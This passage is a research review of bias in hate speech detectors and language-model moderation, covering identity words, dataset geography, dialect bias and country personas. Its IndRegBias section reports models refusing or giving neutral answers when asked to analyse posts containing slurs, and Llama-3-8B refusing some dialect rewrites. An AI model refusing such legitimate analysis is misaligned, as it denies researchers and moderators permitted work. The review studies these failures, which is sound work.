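Detectors learn to treat a harmless word as toxic when most training examples containing it are abusive. Jigsaw found this in its own early model, which scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. It published the failure in 2018 and later ran a public competition to fix it, steps that Hartmann and colleagues call rare among commercial providers.

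The imbalance usually comes from searching for posts by keyword or heated topic, as Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) explain in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*. Researchers who look for abuse of Muslims by searching hostile debates for mentions of Muslims will collect few posts in which Muslims talk about their own lives. The detector then learns to treat the group's name as evidence of abuse, and it flags posts by the people it was meant to protect.

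Individual users can have the same effect. In one widely used dataset of racist and sexist tweets, a single author wrote most of the racist ones, so a classifier trained on it could learn that person's favourite words and topics instead of racism in general.

Labelling by keyword introduces the fault even more directly. *UNITYAI-GUARD* (2025) describes a toxicity detector for seven Indian languages, trained on 888,127 items. Native speakers labelled content by hand, but the team also classed anything containing certain toxic terms as toxic. A model trained this way can't easily learn that people may quote a slur, object to it or use it affectionately. The project does address the shortage of data in Indian languages, and the team checked its 35,000 test items by hand.

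### Why removing the words did not repair the model

Ghosh and colleagues also tried to fix the faults. They had no access to Perspective's training data, so they built a stand-in for Perspective by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small general-purpose language model, on comments that Jigsaw had released for a 2019 competition. They searched for suspicious words with this model and found 150, all of which they had also found with Perspective. They worked with the 120 that appeared in at least ten toxic and ten non-toxic comments.

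They tried three repairs:

- deleting every training comment that contained one of the words
- masking the words, by replacing each with a placeholder for an unknown word
- rebalancing, by training the finished model further on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments for each word

The table shows two of the five measures of bias, averaged over the 120 words, and the model's F1 on toxic comments. The first measure is the chance that a toxic comment without the word scores higher than a harmless comment with it, so 1 is perfect. The second shows whether harmless comments with the word tend to score higher than other harmless comments, from 0 (no difference) to 0.5 (always higher).

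| Model | Toxic comment ranked above harmless one | Excess score of harmless comments | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Deleting | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Masking | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Rebalancing | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.69 |

Deleting and masking slightly worsened the bias on both measures and made the model less accurate. Rebalancing lowered accuracy very little but barely reduced the bias.

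These averages combine groups of words on which the repairs had different effects. The repairs worked best on well-known insults, for which a high score was usually right anyway. All three raised the first measure for these words from 0.71 to about 0.82. For identity words such as "muslim", rebalancing raised it by only 0.01, and the other two repairs lowered it by 0.04. Deleting comments did the most damage to words that had previously had little effect, raising the excess score of harmless comments from 0.12 to 0.20.

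Ghosh and colleagues concluded that the pretrained model was probably responsible. DistilBERT had learned from a large body of general text before its training on Jigsaw's comments. Even if the word "muslim" never appears in the toxicity training data, a model may have learned from the earlier text that the word often appears near words for violence.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The measures compare whole comments, and harmless comments about Muslims may contain other words that raise the score, such as "terrorism" or "ban". Deleting comments that contain the 120 listed words leaves plenty that contain these other words. A direct test would put the 120 words into the template sentences again and check whether they still affected the repaired model's scores. Another test would repeat the repairs on a different pretrained model, since DistilBERT is small and old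 by current standards.

The repairs also could not have taught the model any new slurs, because they covered only words that already appeared in the training comments often enough to delete, mask or balance. A detector that doesn't recognize a local slur needs training posts that contain it.

If pretraining is a cause, filtering the pretraining text may have worsened these errors in later models. Google and DeepMind have reported removing pretraining text that Perspective scored as toxic, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and the company Cohere used a related process. Perspective was known to over-flag African-American English, reclaimed slurs and content about LGBTQ people, so filtering removed a larger share of these than of other text. By the same logic, it could have removed harmless Indian text that mentioned Tamils or Muslims. Researchers often used Perspective to measure the toxicity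 of the resulting models, so the evaluation was unlikely to reveal the filter's mistakes.

### Which countries the labelled posts come from

A detector can learn a local slur from labelled posts only if someone has collected posts from that place. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined where labelled posts had come from. They found 143 candidate datasets in the eight languages that HateDay also covers, and kept the 75 that were about hate speech, documented and still available.

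English accounted for 39% of the datasets and 41% of the labelled posts. Its share of datasets fell steadily, from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023, as researchers published more datasets in Arabic and other languages. Counting by language can be misleading because English, Arabic and Spanish are each spoken in many countries, and the same word can have different meanings in different countries. The Spanish verb "fregar" can have a misogynistic sense in Spain that it lacks in Ecuador. A short form of "Pakistani" is a racial slur in Britain, but Tonneau and colleagues describe it as a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan.

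For these three languages, they therefore tried to locate the people who wrote the posts. They obtained tweet IDs from 19 datasets, looked up each tweet's geotag or the user's profile location, and converted the location to a country. In hand checks, 92% to 96% of the conversions were correct.

More than half of the post authors who could be located in the English datasets were from the United States or Britain. Those two countries, Australia and Canada were over-represented relative to their shares of English speakers and of Facebook and Instagram users, while India, Nigeria and Pakistan were under-represented. In Spanish, most of the located authors came from Chile and Spain, and Colombia, Venezuela and Peru were under-represented. In Arabic, most came from Jordan, largely because one dataset of 403,688 Jordanian tweets makes up 84% of all the Arabic posts in the survey.

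The skew doesn't always favour rich Western countries, and a single team's decision can produce it. Jordan and Chile are prominent because researchers deliberately built datasets for them, whereas creators of English datasets almost never mentioned a country. Much of the English skew comes from Twitter itself, where Americans write a large share of English posts. The mix of countries in the English datasets correlated at 0.99 with the mix on English-language Twitter. However, one dominant country can produce such a high correlation almost alone, and Tonneau and colleagues also found large gaps between the two sets of shares.

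Tonneau and colleagues based their English estimate on the 50,116 posts they could locate, only 8% of those in the English datasets, compared with 52% for Arabic and 27% for Spanish. They also left out datasets that mix English with another language, such as those for Hindi-English and for Nigerian Twitter. Including them would have raised the shares of India and Nigeria. The general finding would probably still hold, since the United States and Britain were so far ahead, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

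The annotators' origins are even less clear. None of the English datasets stated both where the posts came from and where the annotators lived. In Spanish and Arabic, nearly two-thirds of the datasets stated both, and the two at least partly matched. In one English dataset, 48% of the crowdworkers were from Venezuela. Such annotators might miss an American slur as easily as an Indian one, and a detector trained on their labels would learn to miss it too.

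These gaps in the labelled data could help explain why detectors in HateDay did better where the groups targeted in that data matched the groups under attack.

### Whether newer datasets have changed the balance

Researchers have since published much more data from outside the West. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) released *AfriHate*, a set of about 90,000 tweets in 15 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers labelled all the tweets. To find local slurs, the team asked native speakers for keywords, and social media influencers invited their followers to submit more through an anonymous form.

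A list of keywords wasn't enough in the team's first attempt in Hausa. Most of the tweets it found were neutral, because some words are insults in one part of Nigeria and harmless in another. "Aboki" means "friend" in the north but can be an insult in the south. A detector that learned the word from southern posts would flag northerners greeting each other, and a single label for the word across Nigeria would be wrong in one of the two regions.

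The number of hateful posts also varies widely by language. AfriHate has 3,974 in Swahili but only 147 in Zulu and 150 in Yoruba, which is little material for learning a country's slurs.

For India, *IndRegBias* (2026) adds 25,000 comments about regional prejudice, in English and in mixtures of English with Indian languages. The survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) lists other recent additions, including 19,019 training posts in Hindi and Nepali and 5,240 tweets in Arabic and Urdu. The Indian civic technology group Tattle keeps a list of more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes how 8 to 10 contributors met online each week to expand the list. They recorded each slur's severity, what made it objectionable and whether people also used it casually. Knowing about casual use would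 help an auditor decide which slurs a detector should flag regardless of context.

These projects make it easier to build and test detectors for India and parts of Africa. They probably haven't removed the American and British skew in English data, because most of them add other languages and the older English datasets remain in use. Nobody seems to have repeated the country count since 2024, so the current size of the skew is unknown.

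### Identity words and slurs in current models

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services with more than five million queries and found that the services still often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services over-flagged content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people, though OpenAI and Amazon did slightly better than the others. At least two of the services were running model versions from 2023, so the results describe an earlier generation of models.

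Language models have improved on this point, at least for groups that Western researchers usually test. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek Flash and Tencent's Hy4 Preview, in September 2026. They filled in 421 sentence templates from HateCheck with each of seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Only the group changed, so any difference in error rates had to come from the group's name.

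GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of this gap came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups and which accounted for 8 of the model's 13 errors. On sentences identical except for the group named, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8). A neutral mention of a group therefore rarely led these models to flag a sentence.

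The misses were more persistent. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other six groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of an individual but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech.

Giving the models a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. The definition did not mention immigrants, and Hy4's excess misses for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Its explanations cited this omission. A definition that leaves out caste or region might have a similar effect in India, where both are common grounds for abuse.

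Wang and Song's results are the best evidence on current models, but the test sentences were short, artificial and in English. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen it in training, which could make their false positive rates lower than they would be on unfamiliar text. The seven groups also include no nationality and no Indian or African ethnic group, and nobody has shown whether these models would treat "Tamilian" and "Californian" alike.

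*FairI Tales* (2025) had language models make judgements about people with different Indian identities and found a consistent bias against Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, and against people from regions such as Bihar and the North East. The test did not involve hate speech detection. A model with those associations could over-flag harmless posts that mention Dalits or rate abuse of Dalits as less serious, and the result doesn't show which is more likely.

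False positives in language models may also follow whole topics instead of single words. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that political themes had the strongest association with mistaken toxicity verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo had more pronounced stereotypes than models that were less advanced at the time. Replacing one word in a post would not reveal this kind of error, because the post would still be about politics.

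*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) concludes that automated moderation fails to capture how differently members of a community feel about reclaimed slurs. An auditor could copy the design of *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) for slurs in other countries. It takes 100 posts for each of three English slurs, and at least five members of the affected community label every post for the slur's target, its context and whether the use is reclaimed. Quoted hate speech is also difficult to classify. In Wang and Song's test, MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to challenge it.

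There is less evidence on local slurs that models don't know. *Far Out* (2026) tested language models on Australian and Indian English slang and found that they often took expressions literally or replaced them with generic ones. Its researchers think the models understood many of the underlying ideas but handled the local wording poorly. Slang is not the same as abuse, but a model that takes an idiom literally could do the same with an insult.

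*IndRegBias* comes closer to a direct test. Even advanced models had limited success at detecting Indian regional prejudice when given only instructions, and they did much better after training on local data. When comments contained slurs or demeaning stereotypes, the models often gave a neutral answer or refused outright, and these responses were scored as misses. The researchers blame safety training that makes a model treat analysing hate speech like producing it. A model may therefore recognise a slur and still fail to report it, so auditors should count refusals separately from wrong verdicts.

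An auditor can estimate how much of a country gap comes from vocabulary by changing words in the posts that the detector got wrong and scoring them again. In harmless posts that the detector flagged, the auditor replaces the group name with "people" or a neutral group. In hateful posts that it missed, the auditor replaces the local slur with a well-known English one of similar strength. The share of errors that disappear is roughly the share due to words, and repeating the test for a comparison country shows whether that share is larger in one than in the other. The remaining errors may come from the post's grammar, spelling or subject.

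## Testing whether dialect explains a gap

Dialect may explain some of the errors that remain after an auditor replaces the slurs and group names that a detector misreads. A dialect has its own grammar and spelling as well as its own words. A detector trained mostly on standard American English may treat these features as signs of abuse, or miss abuse that contains them. Researchers test for this by comparing a detector's errors on posts by speakers of different dialects, or by rewriting one message in several dialects and checking whether its classification changes.

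### What each test can prove

A detector that wrongly flags 15% of harmless posts in one dialect and 9% in another suppresses a larger share of legitimate speech in the first, whatever the reason. Comparing natural posts can reveal this gap but not its cause, because people who write in different dialects may also discuss different subjects or swear more or less often.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts without a swear word and 25% of harmless posts with one, in every dialect. If 10% of the harmless posts in dialect A and 40% of those in dialect B contain a swear word, the false positive rate is 7% for A and 13% for B, even though the detector does not react to grammar or spelling. An auditor who compared only posts without swear words would find no gap. But if casual swearing is part of how speakers of dialect B ordinarily talk, the detector still serves them worse, because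 it wrongly flags their harmless posts nearly twice as often.

A comparison of natural posts also needs correct labels, because without them a higher flag rate could mean more mistakes or more abuse. The auditor should check misses as well as false positives, because a detector that recognises little of a dialect may flag little of it and so look fair. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system handled worst could look the most fairly treated if they counted only false positives.

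Researchers can test whether dialect causes a gap by rewriting a message in another dialect and checking whether the detector's verdict changes. This is better evidence of cause than comparing different messages, but only if the rewrite keeps the meaning, so that a changed verdict must come from the wording, and resembles what speakers of the dialect write. Parallel texts in several dialects are scarce and human translators are expensive, so researchers usually have a language model or a set of rules do the rewriting.

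Machine-written dialect is often a caricature. When Malik and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B for a British version of a sentence, its output began "Blimey, mate, I'm proper gutted about these young whippersnappers, innit?" Few people in Britain post like that. If a detector classifies such a sentence differently from the original, that shows how it treats Llama's imitation of British English. It might handle real British posts better or worse.

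### African American English

The question dates from 2019, when two teams reported that classifiers flagged African American English far more often than other American English. African American English has its own grammar and is common among Black Americans, though many don't use it and some other people do. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 0.95. In African American English the two sentences mean the same thing, and speakers don't consider the longer one toxic.

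Both teams compared natural tweets and sorted them by dialect with the same tool, which Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had built in 2016. Blodgett's team had matched 59 million tweets with known locations to census data on who lived there, to identify words typical of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods. The tool estimates how much of a tweet's language belongs to each group.

Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used sets of labelled tweets. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively. The evidence is weaker for hate speech, where the error rates were much lower and the gap ran in opposite directions. The first classifier wrongly labelled 0.8% of African American English tweets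 and 3.8% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech, while the second had rates of 1.7% and 0.8%.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained simple word-based classifiers on five datasets. They then ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in African American English and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. In nine of the eleven negative categories, such as hate speech, sexism and harassment, the classifiers flagged the African American English tweets more often. The classifier trained on Davidson's earlier dataset labelled 4.9% of the African American English tweets as hate speech, compared with 1.9% of the white-aligned tweets.

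These tweets had no labels, so Davidson and colleagues tried to rule out a difference in vocabulary by comparing only tweets that shared a word. Most gaps shrank but did not disappear. Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, a classifier trained on another dataset still labelled 7.4% of the African American English tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. Among tweets containing the reclaimed spelling of a slur for Black people, the gap reversed, with the same classifier as before labelling 57.8% of the African American English tweets and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. The reclaimed slur was 15 times as common in the African American English tweets, which must account for some of the original difference. Davidson and colleagues also warn that the tool used to sort tweets by dialect may rely on some of the same words the classifiers treat as abusive,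 which would enlarge the gap.

### What annotators know about the author

The labels are part of the problem. Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets. They told one group the likely dialect of each tweet and that dialect can indicate the author's race, asked a second group to think about the author's likely race, and gave a control group only the text. The table shows the percentage of ratings of African American English tweets that were a definite "yes".

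| What the annotators had | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5 | 26.9 |
| Likely dialect | 33.1 | 23.2 |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1 | 18.0 |

Annotators rated the same tweets as less offensive once they had some idea of who was writing. About three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the experiment doesn't show which ratings were correct. Later work by Sap, reviewed by Sabadin and colleagues, found that annotators who held more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

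If annotators mislabel ordinary African American English as abuse and a classifier learns to do the same, a test that uses their labels counts the classifier's mistakes as correct. The 46.3% false positive rate may therefore be an underestimate. Speakers of the dialect should label the test posts.

### Swearing or grammar

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to find out which features of African American English trigger the classifiers. From 50,000 tweets that Blodgett's tool rated as very likely African American English, they took about 6,000 in which software could replace each swear word with a milder word of similar meaning, and changed nothing else. They then ran both versions through two BERT classifiers trained on the two datasets that Sap's team had used.

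| Percentage of tweets labelled | Original | Swear words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (first classifier) | 96.2 | 64.1 |
| Hate speech (first classifier) | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Abusive (second classifier) | 67.8 | 51.0 |
| Hate speech (second classifier) | 27.9 | 5.5 |

Replacing the swear words removed four-fifths of the second classifier's hate speech labels but a much smaller share of its offensive labels. The edited tweets were still more than twice as likely to be labelled offensive as the full set of 50,000, at 28.5%. When the team checked 50 edited tweets by hand, only 78% had lost every swear word and kept their meaning. The classifier labelled the edited "Brittany dry butt" offensive, as it had the original.

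The team searched for four groups of grammatical features, including "finna" (about to), the habitual "be" in "he be working" and double negatives. The first classifier labelled between 25% and 29% of the tweets in each group as offensive, about the same as in the full set. These features therefore seemed to make little difference among African American English tweets, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of grammar because every tweet in the set was already in that dialect. To test grammar itself, the team would have had to put the same tweets into standard grammar, which they recommend for future work.

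The datasets and classifiers in these studies are old, but a similar gap exists in a model still in use in 2025. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a popular open classifier, gave African American English text an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high as it gave standard American English text, and an average "identity hate" score 8.8 times as high. Ratios of average scores can be large even when few posts reach the threshold for removal, so they don't show how many more posts a platform would remove.

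### Fifteen American cities

If dialect raises the false positive rate, the rate might be higher in cities where more people use a dialect that classifiers misread. Lwowski and colleagues tested this with GeoOLID, their set of 14,090 keyword-filtered tweets from 15 American cities. They chose cities that differed in region, size and ethnic mix. All the tweets came from a collection of Covid-related posts from February to May 2020.

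GeoOLID measures offensive language, not hate speech. Its definition covers insults, threats and any profanity, whether or not the tweet attacks a group. Under this definition, 4,831 of the tweets were offensive. Three graduate students labelled each tweet, and their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47). The researchers then relabelled the disputed tweets themselves, which raised agreement to 0.83. They also treated terms such as "Wuhan virus" and "Kung flu" as always offensive.

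They trained five types of classifier, from a simple linear model to BERT, on an older set of 14,100 tweets labelled under the same definition, then ran them on the tweets from every city. For each city, the table gives the classifiers' average F1 and false positive rate, the share of tweets that were offensive, and the share of residents who were Black or Hispanic. All figures except F1 are percentages.

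| City | F1 | False positive rate | Offensive tweets | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.626 | 16.7 | 38 | 8 | 41 |
| Memphis | 0.704 | 16.2 | 39 | 62 | 10 |
| El Paso | 0.661 | 15.6 | 45 | 4 | 81 |
| Detroit | 0.715 | 15.5 | 40 | 78 | 8 |
| Columbus | 0.652 | 15.3 | 33 | 29 | 8 |
| San Antonio | 0.673 | 15.2 | 40 | 7 | 64 |
| Houston | 0.588 | 14.5 | 32 | 23 | 44 |
| Baltimore | 0.663 | 12.8 | 31 | 58 | 8 |
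| Philadelphia | 0.696 | 12.6 | 35 | 28 | 13 |
| Los Angeles | 0.643 | 12.4 | 31 | 9 | 47 |
| New Orleans | 0.691 | 12.4 | 35 | 54 | 8 |
| Indianapolis | 0.635 | 11.3 | 34 | 28 | 13 |
| Chicago | 0.629 | 11.2 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| New York | 0.621 | 10.6 | 27 | 22 | 28 |
| Miami | 0.660 | 9.3 | 23 | 13 | 70 |

(Lwowski and colleagues print 7.0% for Miami's Hispanic share, but their own population counts give 70%. Their figures for Philadelphia duplicate those for Indianapolis, apparently by mistake.)

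Across 15 cities, F1 ranged from 0.588 in Houston to 0.715 in Detroit. F1 tends to be higher where more of the posts are offensive, but that explains little of this gap, because random guessing scored 0.348 in Houston and 0.367 in Detroit. Chance probably widened the gap, since these two cities were the extremes. The false positive rate also depended heavily on the classifier, averaging 8.6% across all the cities for BERT and 20.1% for the linear model.

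Dialect did matter for individual tweets. Using Blodgett's tool, the team found a false positive rate of 15.4% on 3,392 tweets in African American English and 9.2% on 5,789 in standard American English. The margin of error on this 6.2-point gap is about 1.4 points. The true gap could be larger, because the definition counted all profanity as offensive. A classifier that flagged a tweet for using "his ass" to mean "him" would have been correct according to the labels.

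Yet the cities' false positive rates had almost no correlation with their shares of Black residents (0.10) or Hispanic residents (−0.02). This is largely because even a big difference in dialect use would change a city's rate only slightly. If tweets in African American English made up 30 percentage points more of one city's harmless tweets than of another's, the 6.2-point gap would raise its false positive rate by only about 1.9 points (0.30 × 6.2). The actual rates differ by up to 7.4 points, so other causes can easily hide the effect of dialect. Many Black residents also seldom or never tweet in African American English.

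Fifteen cities are too few to show that population has no effect. With a measured correlation of 0.10, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. A single city can also change the result. Without Miami, which has a large Hispanic population and the lowest false positive rate, the correlation with the Hispanic share rises to about 0.24.

The false positive rate followed the share of offensive tweets much more closely, with a correlation of 0.81. In some cities the filters may have picked up more angry arguments, including harmless tweets that sounded hostile. If so, the gaps between cities would come partly from sampling and partly from what people in each city were arguing about.

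### Topic, stance and spelling

Lwowski and colleagues read up to 100 offensive tweets per city that the best classifier had labelled as harmless. In El Paso, Phoenix, San Antonio and Houston, all in states that border Mexico, a large share of these tweets were racist. Many described migrants as a "horde" bent on violence, which the classifier missed because the tweets used no swear words or slurs. Tweets about the border were most common in Texas, Arizona, New Mexico and California, so this weakness affected those places most.

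In New Orleans, Philadelphia and Memphis, more of the misses were profanity in altered spellings, such as "phucking" and "biatches". The pandemic caused errors everywhere, because the classifiers had learned from tweets written before "Wuhan virus" became an insult.

This reading covered only missed tweets, so it helps explain the gaps in F1 but not directly those in the false positive rate. It still shows why an auditor should check the subject matter before blaming dialect for a gap between places. A border-city resident could post the "horde" tweets in standard English. Comparing posts on the same subject from both places would separate the effect of dialect from that of subject matter, if the sample has enough such posts.

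### The New Zealand case

A word can also cause false positives merely because its spelling resembles a slur. Wong's *Geographic Dialect Bias in Multiclass Classification Models* tested two classifiers, one trained on American tweets and one on Indian YouTube comments, on monthly samples of tweets from New Zealand, the United States and India between 2018 and 2023. They often wrongly flagged New Zealand tweets containing "bugger" or "trigger" as offensive. The errors with "bugger" look like a failure to understand the dialect, because the word is a mild and common expression of annoyance in New Zealand.

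An earlier experiment suggests a different cause, the spelling of certain words. Wong (2024), in *Sociocultural Considerations in Monitoring Anti-LGBTQ+ Content on Social Media*, describes applying a 2017 classifier, trained on American tweets, to New Zealand posts. It labelled tweets with "bugger", "digger", "stagger" and "trigger" as hate speech, so rural areas appeared more hateful than the country as a whole. "Stagger" and "trigger" are standard English everywhere, but all four words share an ending with a slur for Black people. The classifier may have been reacting to those letters, in which case it would misread American tweets about diggers too. New Zealanders would have their tweets mislabelled more often only if they used such words more.

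Wong found stronger evidence of this kind of error in a newer classifier, which seems to have confused "Dylan", "Mike" and "like" with a slur for lesbians. Modern classifiers split words into fragments, and these words share fragments with the slur. An auditor can test this explanation by putting the suspect words into harmless sentences of standard English. If the detector flags those too, the cause is spelling rather than dialect.

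The same study shows that comparing natural posts without labels can mislead, because which countries look more hateful can depend on a classifier's training data. Wong trained two classifiers to find anti-LGBTQ+ posts, one on tweets collected by searching for slurs and the other on comments on Indian YouTube videos, and ran both on tweets from 12 countries. The classifier trained on tweets flagged a higher share in Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and the United States than in Ghana, India, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan and the Philippines. The one trained on Indian comments showed the opposite pattern and flagged about 50 times as many tweets overall. Many of the tweets it flagged contained words such as "bible" and "god", so it may have been detecting religion. Without labels, Wong could not measure either classifier's error rates.

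### One message in several dialects

The rewriting test by Malik and colleagues compared dialect with a stated ethnicity in four language models. Of its 3,000 sentences, 600 were hateful. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that flipped, with stated ethnicity first and dialect second in each cell.

| Model | African American | British | Indian | Jamaican | Singaporean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
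| Llama-3-8B | 24.0 / 14.4 | 12.7 / 12.6 | 22.9 / 14.1 | 18.5 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 15.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.7 / 10.1 | 3.2 / 12.6 | 3.3 / 12.0 | 3.5 / 8.9 | 3.0 / 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13.3 / 20.0 | 10.0 / 20.6 | 12.5 / 20.9 | 11.5 / 22.6 | 9.5 / 23.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.3 / 8.5 | 1.8 / 10.5 | 2.2 / 10.7 | 1.9 / 7.7 | 1.8 / 10.5 |

Dialect flipped more verdicts than stated ethnicity did in 16 of the 20 comparisons, and all four exceptions came from Llama-3-8B, the smallest model. Developers may have trained the stronger models not to react to the name of an ethnic group, but that training may not carry over to dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that language models can be covertly prejudiced against dialects, and estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections.

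The labels flipped in a different direction from what the 2019 studies would suggest. GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-70B mostly still labeled harmless sentences as harmless in dialect, but more often changed hateful ones to "not hateful", so the greater risk with these models was missed abuse. Harmless sentences were more likely to be relabeled as hateful with African American or Jamaican markers than with the others, which is closer to the earlier findings.

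The rewriting itself probably produced some of the flips. For 372 of the 15,000 dialect versions, Llama-3-8B returned a refusal message instead of a rewrite. Malik and colleagues don't say whether they removed these. Any hateful sentence replaced by a refusal would flip to "not hateful" for reasons unrelated to dialect. If all 372 did so, they would account for 2.5 percentage points of GPT-4-turbo's average flip rate of 9.6%, or about a quarter of it.

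Rewriting sentences in British dialect usually changed about as many verdicts as rewriting them in the other dialects, so perhaps any unusual rewording changes verdicts. The study had no control to test this, such as a second version of each sentence in standard English.

*Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of safety filters for image generators, includes a control. It added typing errors to standard English prompts until they differed from the originals, in a model's internal representation, by as much as the dialect versions did. It then compared how filters handled the misspelled prompts and the dialect ones. If, for example, a filter catches 10 percentage points less harmful text in dialect than in standard English, and 7 points less in misspelled standard English, only 3 points of the gap are specific to dialect.

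Malik and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier. Changing the dialect flipped about half as many of GPT-4-turbo's verdicts as GPT-3.5-turbo's, so stronger models may well flip fewer. An auditor should rerun the test on whichever model a platform uses.

### Fifty dialects, but for disinformation

*DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026), the widest rewriting test, checks whether disinformation detectors still work when false claims are rewritten in 50 English dialects. It does not test hate speech detection, but it is useful here because it rewrites the text with fixed rules instead of a language model.

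The rules come from Multi-VALUE, a program with 189 grammatical changes drawn from a linguists' atlas of English varieties. For example, it turns "We need to do this" into "We are needing to do this". It applies a change more often if the change is more common in the dialect. In earlier tests, native speakers found over 95% of its changes acceptable. The program cannot reject or soften a hateful sentence, and anyone can inspect its rules. But the rules change only grammar, leaving out the slang, spelling and tone that a hate speech detector would also have to handle.

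The team produced 194,960 texts from nine existing collections of true and false claims, and tested 16 detectors. Nearly all the classifiers trained on standard American English lost between 1.4 and 3.6 points of F1 when claims written by people appeared in dialect. Zero-shot language models lost far more. Mistral-7B, the best of them, fell by 11 points to 78.3%, and Gemma-3-1B fell by 27. All of these models have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results give little evidence about the much larger models now available.

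The hardest dialects for the detectors included Maltese English, Australian vernacular English and the English of south-east England, so the losses were not limited to non-Western countries. In 81% of the false positives that dialect caused, the detector's confidence was above 0.95, so moving the threshold would do little to fix them.

Lucas and colleagues regard the losses they measured as a minimum, because real dialect differs from standard English in more than grammar. The same seems likely for hate speech, where much depends on a slur, a joke or a tone of voice. This remains a guess, because there is no collection of disinformation that people wrote in these dialects to compare with the texts generated by rules.

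An auditor can avoid most of the weaknesses of machine-written dialect by starting from real posts. Speakers of the dialect label a sample, then take the posts the detector misjudged and rewrite them in standard English, keeping the meaning and the level of rudeness. They also write a second dialect version of each of these posts, to show how often any rewording changes the detector's verdict. If the detector gets the standard versions right much more often than the second dialect versions, dialect explains that part of the gap. The test needs only a few hundred posts per dialect, few enough to rewrite by hand.

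## Telling a language model which country is involved

A trained classifier receives only the post, but a language model's prompt can also name a country. A prompt may name one for two reasons.

A moderator may name the country because the platform has to follow that country's law or wants its verdicts to match opinion there. An assistant may also add the country without being asked. ChatGPT and similar products store facts about their users, including where they live, and reuse them in later conversations. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), assistants often insert these memories into the prompt as a flat list. Someone in Riyadh and someone in Chicago who ask whether the same comment is hate speech could then get different answers, even if neither mentioned where they live. They may not know that their location can change the verdict.

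### Country personas in five open models

Piot and colleagues tested the assistant's case. They started from MetaHate, which combines 36 English hate speech datasets, and took the 24,132 posts whose author's country was known. They kept 4,826 of these for testing.

Each model classified every test post once without a country and once as a person from each of twelve countries: Nigeria, Uganda, Cuba, Nicaragua, Belarus, Russia, Afghanistan, Brunei, China, North Korea, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. The researchers picked these at random from countries that rank near the bottom for human rights or LGBTQ equality, or whose laws require wives to obey their husbands. They wanted to see whether the models would apply Western stereotypes of such places. The prompt told the model to adopt the identity of someone from the country, to answer in "strict accordance with the nature of this identity", and to reply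 True for hate speech or False for anything else.

The five models were small or mid-sized, with 3.8 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of hateful posts each missed and its macro F1.

| Model | Missed, no country | Missed, persona | Macro F1, no country | Macro F1, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 32.4 | 71.4 | 0.743 | 0.627 |
| Mistral Nemo | 17.0 | 30.7 | 0.806 | 0.751 |
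| Gemma 3 | 54.1 | 75.1 | 0.608 | 0.561 |
| DeepSeek R1 (small version) | 42.4 | 31.8 | 0.741 | 0.554 |
| Phi 4 mini | 7.7 | 6.1 | 0.664 | 0.596 |

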